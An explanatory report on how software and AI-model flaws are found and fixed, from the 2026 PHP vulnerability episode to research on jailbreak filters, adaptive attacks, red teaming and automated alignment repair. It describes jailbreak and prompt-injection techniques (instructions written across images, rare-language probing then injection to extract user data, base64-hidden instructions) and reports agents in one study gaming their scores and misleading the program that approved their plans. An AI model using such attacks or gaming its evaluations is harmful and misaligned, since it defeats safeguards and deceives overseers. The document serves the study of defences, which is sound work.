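| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif starts auditing PHP with OpenAI's models, at the Foundation's request |
| 11 August | Calif reports a way to attack PHP through the problem, and OpenAI reports the same cause |
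| 24 August and 18 September | The security firm Wiz, then OpenAI, report further ways to attack |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP brings the release forward from 22 to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of a working attack by mistake |
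| 21 October, about 02:00 | Earliest exploit code that Amazon found that day |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

The slowest stage was developing the fix, before the race to install it began. In 2024 nobody knew how to use the flaw to attack PHP, and the developers gave priority to flaws that were clearly dangerous. The repairs they considered could have broken existing programs or let attackers crash servers, and some required changes to extensions that other people maintained. The security team could not reach a consensus. The PHP Foundation, which has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, later called this a structural failure. Even after 11 August, when the fix was the top priority, the work took 71 days.

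During those weeks, more and more people had to be told. Linux distributors, for example, received the patch in advance so that their users could install it on release day. All had agreed to an embargo, under which they would publish nothing before the release. A consultant who posted the CVE numbers apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo. Chainguard's early release gave attackers more than six hours to compare the fixed software with the old version. The Foundation criticised the company for this. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, saying that he had consulted several other researchers and had released the fix to everyone, including non-customers.

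The attempt on 17 October came from an anonymised address three days before the CVE numbers leaked, and Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Someone may have passed on the details, or the attacker may have found the flaw independently, which would be one of the rare observed cases of an attacker rediscovering a flaw that defenders were keeping secret. Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, but that is weaker evidence of overlap because they were working on the same programme with similar tools.

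After the release, attacks grew much as they had in the Symantec records. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that its network received thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by that evening.

#### How many owners installed the fix

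Censys, a company that scans the internet, first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable PHP installations. By early November the number had fallen to about 29 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that over 50 million installations had been exposed and more than half still lacked the fix. The two reports start from different totals, but together they suggest that most owners who were going to patch did so in the first weeks.

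The counts have errors in both directions. Scanners rely on the version number that a server announces, and many administrators turned that announcement off after the disclosure, which removed their servers from the count whether or not they had been patched. Some suppliers also add the fix to an old version without changing its number, so a safe server can look vulnerable.

Much of the delay came from practical obstacles rather than carelessness. Customers of shared hosting had to wait for their provider. PHP no longer supports version 8.1 and older, but 73 per cent of installations were running unsupported versions, and moving a site to a newer version can mean rewriting parts of it. The developers made an exception and published minimal source-code fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1. Some organisations that could not patch in time shut their sites down, including London's Metropolitan Police,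 Dutch government services and the St. Louis Fed's economic database.

#### What the attackers achieved

About three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly into firewalls whose administration pages faced the internet. Some experts thought the panic was overblown because a working attack needs details of the target's particular build of PHP, which an attacker cannot easily learn from outside. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 objected to the headline numbers because counts of exposed servers and attempted attacks don't measure how many servers attackers took over.

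Later reports were worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Check Point, which makes security equipment, had traced attacks on its own gateways back to 30 October, and that these involved back doors and tools for destroying data. Cybernews reported that another firm had found dozens of compromised firewalls, and that suspected China-linked hackers had used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government. Attackers who only read a server's memory could also have stolen passwords, and installing the fix does not stop them from using those.

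As Tom's Hardware noted, the flaws were arguably harmless as long as nobody could exploit them. This is Rescorla's case for silence, and it was fairly strong in 2024. It weakened once AI tools could work out an attack in under two weeks, because other people could presumably use similar tools. The Foundation's real mistake was letting two quiet years pass without settling on a repair.

Two days after the October release, PHP announced another flaw, which it judged unlikely to matter in practice and left for a regular release. On 19 November it fixed that flaw and 17 others. Seven of the 18 were critical, but those seven affected only unusual configurations. Several flaws were memory errors of the same kind as one of those from October. As with Heartbleed, a famous flaw led people to examine the code, and they found more.

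### A hundred thousand flaws in a year

VulnCheck's count of CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, reaching 100,222 that afternoon. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, more than double its total of 48,150 for all of 2025, with more than six weeks of the year left. Google recorded 5,045 new CVEs in January and 10,740 in August. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the growth to AI searches for vulnerabilities, in which Project Glasswing had only a small part.

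VulnCheck knew of 1,363 exploited flaws among the year's CVEs, about 1.4 per cent, a share that had stayed roughly constant. Google put the share at 0.23 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The two organisations presumably require different evidence before they call a flaw exploited. Google's share also seems to have held steady, since the 127 exploited flaws it counted for 2025 would be 0.26 per cent of CVE.ICU's total for that year.

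A stable share of a doubled total means that attackers used about twice as many flaws. If searchers had only been adding obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the share should have halved. The searchers may be finding flaws that attackers would have found anyway, which would make searching worthwhile. Or publication may itself lead to some of the attacks, by giving attackers twice as many n-days to choose from. Google's example fits both explanations. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, with five more groups doing so within seven. Separating the two explanations would require knowing which flaws attackers had before publication. The closest available evidence is Google's zero-day counts, which rose much less than the n-day counts. This suggests that publication led to part of the increase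 in attacks.

The 1.4 per cent also means that about 72 of every 73 fixes close a flaw that nobody is known to have attacked. Installing those 72 still helps a little, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers may switch to another flaw when the one they prefer is fixed. Whether that gain justifies the work depends on how the fixes arrive. In November Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025. Windows updates are cumulative, so a customer cannot install fixes for only the 17 or so flaws that attackers might use, and installing the rest takes little extra work. But a company with a thousand separate products has to schedule and test each update, so the order in which it installs them matters a great deal.

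### Choosing what to fix first

Many organisations have worked through flaws by their score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Severity says little about whether anyone will attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security response teams that publishes EPSS, compared the two on its own data from October 2023:

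| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of fixes that closed an attacked flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3% | 63% | 65% |

A company with 10,000 flaws would fix about 5,700 under the CVSS rule and about 270 under the EPSS rule, but the EPSS list misses over a third of the flaws that attackers went on to use. EPSS also uses signs such as published exploit code, so its score for a flaw may rise only after attackers have the code. It doesn't account for whether a particular company's machine is reachable.

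The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have demonstrably used. An entry there is strong evidence of danger, but by then somebody has already become a victim. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that combines the catalogue with three other considerations. Federal agencies must ask:

- whether the affected system faces the internet
- whether the flaw is in the catalogue
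- whether an attacker could automate the whole attack
- whether a successful attacker would gain partial or full control

The answers to CISA's questions set the deadline. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. Three days is far shorter than the 55 Verizon measured, though zero-days and attacks like those on PHP would still come before the deadline. CISA's question about automation can be hard to answer early on. Weeks after the PHP release, security firms still disagreed about how easily one attack could work against many servers.

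### When the fix does the damage

Installing fixes quickly carries its own risk, because some fixes are faulty. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin et al., 2011) examined fixes for bugs that users had encountered in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Between 14.8 and 24.4 per cent of the fixes were wrong and affected users. About 43 per cent of the wrong fixes, or 6 to 10 per cent of all fixes, led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Developers who had never worked on the files concerned wrote 27 per cent of the wrong fixes. The study covers all kinds of bugs and is fifteen years old, so the rate for today's security patches may differ, but developers still work in a hurry and on unfamiliar code.

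An owner can reduce the risk from faulty patches by letting others install first. Beattie and colleagues calculated in 2002 that the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after release, by which time other users had found the bad ones. Suppose a new patch has a 4 per cent chance of breaking a company's order system, at a cost of £25,000, and other customers will expose half of the bad patches within a week. Waiting a week then saves £500 on average. If a break-in would cost £500,000 and the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 a day, a week's delay costs about £350 on average, slightly less than it saves. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a day, the delay costs about £3,500 and the company should patch at once. Schemes such as EPSS and BOD 26-04 are useful because they help an owner tell these two situations apart.

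A series of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether organisations had become too hasty in installing fixes. On 13 November, Microsoft's e-mail, calendar and meeting services failed for about a day in more than 70 countries. That week, JPMorgan also reported disruptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the US, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems.

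Several current and former officials linked recent outages to patching. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruption. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports the view of Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, that organisations were applying several updates at once to systems built for a slower pace. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected that patching also caused the NSA's outage.

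The organisations gave other causes. Microsoft blamed server problems and found no sign of malicious activity. The FAA cited instability in its "legacy equipment", and the NSA reported a temporary degradation during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related.

The two accounts could both be true, because "server problems" describes what failed but not why, and routine maintenance often includes installing patches. Old equipment may fail because the software around it has changed, or because of its age. The officials who blamed patching offered a plausible mechanism but no record of a specific patch causing a specific failure, and Neuberger presented her account as a suspicion. Each organisation has logs of what it changed and when, and publishing them would settle the matter.

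## Experiments on finding and fixing flaws in learned models

PHP's developers repaired their software by changing particular lines of code, but a learned model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together. Each weight can affect many answers, so a developer can instead train the model further, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit what it may do. Experiments on these repairs mostly measure how often an attack still succeeds afterwards, because they can rarely show that the flaw is gone.

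### What a fix can be

Developers can retrain a model by continuing its training on examples of its failures, paired with the answers it should have given. This changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so a chatbot trained to refuse questions about poisons may start refusing to say which mushrooms are safe to eat. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an experiment on automated repair, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) therefore rejected any training method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also warn that fixing one flaw can make another worse.

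A filter, which developers often call a guardrail or classifier, leaves the model's flaw in place and makes its own mistakes. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95 per cent of attacks but wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of other messages. Out of a million messages, it would block 95 attacks and about 1,000 harmless messages. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless messages.

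Restrictions work regardless of what the model has learned. The developer of an e-mail assistant could require the user's approval before the assistant writes to a new address. A hidden instruction to forward invoices to a stranger would then fail, however it was worded, unless the user approved the message. But the user would also have to approve every legitimate message to a new contact, and the rule would not stop an attack that makes the assistant summarise a message falsely.

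A programmer who adds a length check to prevent a buffer overflow knows it will stop every input that is too long, but a developer who retrains or filters a model has tested only a sample of inputs and has to guess how the model will treat the others.

### Adversarial training as a loop

Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the search for flaws part of training itself in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their method, adversarial training, was designed for image classifiers and repeats four steps:

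1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, search for the small change that most increases the model's error, without exceeding a fixed size of change.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error on the changed images.
4. Take the next batch and search again, since the adjusted model has different weak points.

In mathematical terms, the training tries to solve

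min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. S is the set of permitted changes, δ is one of them, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. E means the average over all images. The search in step 2 maximises the loss, and the adjustment in step 3 minimises the resulting average.

Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.1 on an original photograph and 4 on the worst permitted change to it, while another has losses of 0.5 and 1. Ordinary training favours the first setting and adversarial training the second. The second setting's higher loss on the original photograph illustrates why adversarially trained models often do somewhat worse on ordinary images.

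*Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) explains that a model resists every attack in S, the set of allowed changes, if its average worst-case loss falls almost to zero. In practice, the search finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst one. Madry and colleagues argued that a network trained against their search method would also withstand a wide range of other attacks, but their argument covers only changes within S. For images, S can be defined by a limit on how much each pixel changes, but nobody has a comparable definition of all the ways to phrase a harmful request.

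### How defences fare when attackers adapt

Developers of defences for language models have often trained on a fixed collection of known attacks instead of searching for new ones during training, and they have tended to test on such a collection too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. The team's programs proposed inputs, scored how well each one worked, and used the scores to improve the next attempts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break some of the defences.

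| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
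| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2 per cent of the attacks in a standard test set but 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. The defences cannot be ranked by these percentages, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test, and the tests differed.

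In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with hundreds of people, but a popular product also faces hundreds of people. Nasr and colleagues concluded that an evaluation can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust, which is close to what James Anderson's panel wrote about tiger teams in 1972.

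The study did not tightly limit the attackers' computing, because it tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. By Marcel Böhme's measure, a defence has some value if it forces every attacker to use days of computing. Some of the attacking programs also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a company can keep private. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as a limited safeguard against unsophisticated attackers.

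Each defence also stayed fixed while the attackers improved, so the experiment shows what happens to a one-off repair, but not what happens when a developer sees the new attacks and repairs the system again.

### Blocking a family of attacks from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of that second repair. They were pessimistic about permanent defences and quoted Carlini's view that a decade of work on image classifiers had brought "limited progress". They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks, which get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, and quickly block the whole family each one belongs to.

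Researchers tested six published families of jailbreak against three language models, each behind a filter that checked requests. Another language model used a few successful examples from each family to write about 1,000 variants per family, and the researchers compared five ways of using these variants to update the defence. Retraining the filter worked best. With one example per family, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kind, and more than 15-fold for versions modified to simulate an attacker's next move.

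Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. A filter retrained only on the original examples still let through 12 per cent of attacks, averaged over both sets, compared with about 1.3 per cent when retrained with the full set of variants. Text-matching rules written by a language model did well on new attacks of the same kind but much worse on the modified ones.

Retraining hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. This result is slightly optimistic, because the harmless requests used in retraining came from the same collection of chats as those in the test.

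A 15-fold reduction in a jailbreak's success rate can matter a good deal if the developer is watching. If the rate falls from 40 per cent to 2.7 per cent and attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 37 attempts on average instead of two or three, and each gives the developer another chance to notice. But 37 attempts may not be enough to prevent harm if a single answer could cause a disaster, and Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response is inadequate on its own in such cases. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Their modified attacks were not aimed at the retrained filters, so a real attacker could do better.

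*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that its filter needed between 2 and 38 training updates, depending on the attack, to reach its best performance against a new kind of jailbreak, with a median of 2. It learned some of the more complex kinds more slowly and often never blocked them as fully. *DARWIN* (2026) trained its filter in advance against a program that keeps developing new jailbreak strategies, an approach similar to adversarial training on images. The filter caught an average of 95.0 per cent of unsafe material on nine benchmarks. Those benchmarks are fixed collections, so the figure is open to the objection that Nasr and colleagues raised.

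#### A loop in commercial use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese security company Sangfor has run a loop of this kind on its filter since April 2026. Sangfor's security staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, their own tests, research papers and online forums. A program also looks for harmful subjects that the filter has never learned. It measures how far each conversation lies from the training data, groups the most distant ones, and passes any group of at least 30 to the staff.

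After the staff confirm a threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new harmful subject, such as gambling, the harmless examples deal with the same subject, so that the filter does not learn to block every mention of it. The current filter tends either to block nearly everything about an unfamiliar subject or to let nearly everything through, so the agents then check which error it makes and adjust the examples to correct it.

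An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours of work before. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without human help, whereas the staff had previously managed three or four a month. On six of the threats, the updated filter outperformed fixed filters up to five times its size.

The 16 to 24 hours begin when staff confirm a threat. An attack may have gone unnoticed for weeks before that, and the system needs at least 30 examples to start. Sangfor employees are among the paper's authors. A threat presumably counts as dealt with when the new filter passes the company's own tests. The paper does not report how often attackers then found a way round the update.

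### What better filters cost

Anthropic's work on filters went through several rounds of attack and repair. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described one filter for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of harmful and permitted content, so staff could update the list and generate new examples when threats changed. The system increased computation by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of real users' requests.

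Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past these filters because each checked only the request or only the answer. An answer that looks harmless alone may be dangerous when read with the request. The team therefore built a filter that reads both together while the model is writing. This addresses a whole class of attacks, as Böhme recommends, but the new filter cost 50% more to run.

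The next two versions needed less computation because they ran only a light check on most conversations. In the final version, a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal signals, checks every conversation with almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5 per cent of them to a larger filter, and the system combines the results of both. The two work well together partly because they tend to make different mistakes.

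Anthropic paid testers to look for ways to get past each version on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious flaw if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Cost relative to the older design | Users' requests refused | Attempts | Serious flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
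| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One filter for the whole conversation | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cheap filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The large fall in running cost is plausible. If the older design still added 23 per cent to the cost of running the model, the newest would add less than 1 per cent. Refusals fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent of requests, but the team's own rebuilt version of the older design already refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did, so chemists and biologists may get more refusals than other users.

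The evidence for better protection is weaker. If the final version were as easy to break as the first, 198,000 attempts should have revealed three or four serious flaws, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12 per cent. The differences among the three later versions could easily be due to chance. The protected models, rewards and questions also changed between rounds.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version, and nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the third version either, but expert testers outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A successful attack can also make the model less capable. Two methods of evading the older filters lowered a model's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 49 and 32.3 per cent.

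### Does more computing favour the attacker or the defender?

Attackers and defenders can both improve by spending more, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compares what each gains. The researchers ran three automated attacks on models of very different sizes, mostly on simple tasks such as recognising spam. Size alone did not reliably protect a model. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against a model with 12 billion weights. On spam, a 50-fold increase in size in the middle of the range made the attack more successful.

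Adversarial training helped at every model size, but when the defender doubled the computing used for it, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling their own. If the attacker's computing had to grow only as the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues thought that this might eventually give defence the advantage if the trend continued. The comparison also understates the defender's position, because a defender trains a model once for everyone, while the attacks in this study had to search afresh for each input.

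A defender can also use more compute when the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two OpenAI models reason for longer before answering, without training them against attacks. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only while attackers could not see the reasoning. When they could, longer reasoning made the models easier to attack. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so it supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it. Unlike a patch, extra reasoning also costs money on every request, including harmless ones.

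### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer may test a few thousand requests before release and then receive billions. The Good–Turing formula can use those tests to estimate the chance of new behaviour, but it gives little information about a particular failure that no test has shown. A language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore got more information from each test by measuring the probability that the question would produce a harmful answer, even when the answer they received was harmless.

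They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. Their rule is

−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d × log n

where c and d come from fitting a line to the ten highest values in the test. In practice this means that each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion. Suppose one question in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the rule predicts about 10⁻²·⁷ for one question in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁸ for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 questions would probably show no failure at all, but a release that received 100,000 should include a question that fails about one time in 60.

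Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts can also help testers choose between a model that writes better test questions and one that writes cheaper ones. Choosing this way gave the better use of a fixed budget 63 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent when the choice made a large difference.

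The forecasts were tested on at most a thousand times as many questions as they were based on, far short of the billions asked in real use. The tests also assumed that future questions resemble past ones, whereas an attacker changes questions in response to refusals. A tenfold error is tolerable when deciding where to look next, but not when certifying that something will never happen.

Other methods need fewer samples. If a question produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, 500 ordinary samples have only about a 5 per cent chance of including one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model so that it misbehaves more often, samples from the altered copy, and weights each answer by how likely the original would have been to produce it. This can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in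 Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the chance that prompts from a given collection would make a model consume extreme amounts of resources. The estimates varied substantially among the 12 models and with the choice of prompts, so a developer has to repeat the work for each new model and group of users.

### Automated researchers and known failures

If a developer already has good tests for a failure, AI can now do much of the repair. Chen and colleagues, who mostly work at Anthropic, chose ten failures that public tests measured, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The models had these failures without anyone planting them. For each failure, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half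 an hour, received its scores and tried again.

Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed, combined across three to five tests as a geometric mean. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero, so an agent could not win by improving on one test alone. The agents never saw the test questions. In a separate experiment, methods developed against a single test did not carry over to others.

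For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the result on another test that the agents did not know about. Selected methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the failure in multi-turn conversations where another program tried to provoke it. But the methods did not eliminate the failures. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23.3 and 29.4 per cent of the gap.

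The team also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and partly reflects lucky scores. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

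Agents sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score, and others had copied the format of a test or misled the program that approved their plans. None of the flagged methods was among those the team reported, but the monitor was an AI model and could have missed cleverer cheating.

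In a trial closer to commercial use, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 against all ten failures at once. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on the behavioural tests, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. Chen and colleagues point out that the trial provides little evidence about failures outside the ten.

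The jailbreak tests consisted of known attacks, and no people tried to break the repaired models. Defences trained on known attacks had looked good in similar tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. The agents also could not work on a failure that had no test, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the obstacles to the method. In open-source software in 2026, searchers found flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. For the failures in this study, the harder part is finding them and building reliable tests, after which an agent can partly repair one in a few hours.

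### Which of the four conditions hold

Speed is the easiest condition to meet for a hosted model, and Sangfor updated its filter within about a day of confirming a threat. Attackers cannot compare the old and new versions line by line, as they did with PHP, but they can send requests to see what has changed. None of this helps with a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because they can keep running the old version without a filter. For hosted models, most of the delay is in noticing an attack, and none of these experiments measured how long that takes.

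Even the better fixes usually leave some of the failure in place. They pass developers' checks for needless refusals and lost abilities, but those checks cover only what somebody thought to measure. Only restrictions come close to removing a flaw completely, and the experiments here mostly tested retraining and filters.

Attackers and testers seem much more likely to find the same family of attacks than the same individual attack. Peng and colleagues could block hundreds of attacks after seeing one example because the attacks in a family resemble each other. But all six families came from published research. Expert testers broke Anthropic's third version when paid testers had not, which suggests that skilled attackers may find methods that ordinary testing misses. No study has measured how often attackers and testers independently find the same jailbreak.

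The evidence for depletion is the weakest. Adaptive attackers beat all 12 defences in 2025, including those trained on earlier attacks, and the measured fall in the attack rate on Anthropic's filters is based on a handful of finds. New models with new abilities and new weights also appear every few months, so a repair to one model's weights does not automatically carry over to the next. The collection of attacks, the tests and the training methods do carry over, as when Chen and colleagues applied their methods to larger models. A separate filter can also be moved from one model to another, although a probe has to be retrained because it reads the internal signals of a particular model.

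## Evidence from learned models in use

Developers' staff, government testers and outsiders seeking rewards look for flaws in models already in public use. They rarely publish how many flaws they find or how many are fixed. Most of the useful evidence is about how much time or money a successful attack takes, which is how Marcel Böhme proposed to measure security.

### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, at first to test ordinary software and older kinds of learned model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products between 2021 and October 2024. The team only looks for flaws, and the staff who build each product are responsible for fixing them.

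The testers mostly used simple methods. Researchers often attack a model by computing from its weights which input will do the most damage, but the testers found that careful wording often worked just as well. One model that accepted pictures and text usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the same instructions across a picture. In another operation, the testers prompted an application in a language that is rare in training data, which revealed the names of its internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions and extracted private user data.

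Some of the flaws had nothing to do with the model. A video-processing service used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, and an attacker could have used a specially made file to reach the service's internal network. The developers installed a current version, which closed the known flaw, and moved it to an isolated environment, which limited the harm from any other flaw in FFmpeg.

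It is harder to know what to repair when a model gives a harmful answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers may not know how often the prompt will produce that answer, why it did, or which other prompts would do the same. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Fifty attempts are enough to reveal a common bias but would often miss a rare failure.

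New abilities can also create new flaws. A small model that cannot read base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, is immune to instructions hidden in it, but a larger model may read and obey them. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak. Microsoft put Phi-3 through repeated rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect such rounds to make attacks more expensive but never to finish the work of securing a model.

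Microsoft's account of its red teaming does not report how many flaws the team found, how many the product staff repaired, or whether the repairs held up in later operations. A year earlier, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) had argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Microsoft's account claims much less than that, and its cases show that the testers found real flaws. Without counts, though, it cannot show that the products became safer.

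### How long experts need to defeat a safeguard

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release, has published some of the missing measurements. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which each work for a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) reports that they had found one in every system they had tested by 18 December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing.

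Two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart, give the clearest sign of progress. An expert defeated the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an already public jailbreak. Defeating the second system's safeguards took over seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

Each figure is the time to one success, which depends partly on luck. If the two systems had been equally hard to break and successes came at random, the second would have taken at least 40 times as long as the first in about one pair of tests in 41. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, unless AISI chose this pair because the contrast was large. But the first time mostly reflects the developer's failure to block a known attack, while the second reflects how hard it was to invent a new one.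 A developer could get much of this improvement just by collecting public jailbreaks and training against them. The tests also compared two systems, so they do not show how much one developer's repairs improved a single system.

Protection varied considerably within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates between models. AISI attributed the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards.

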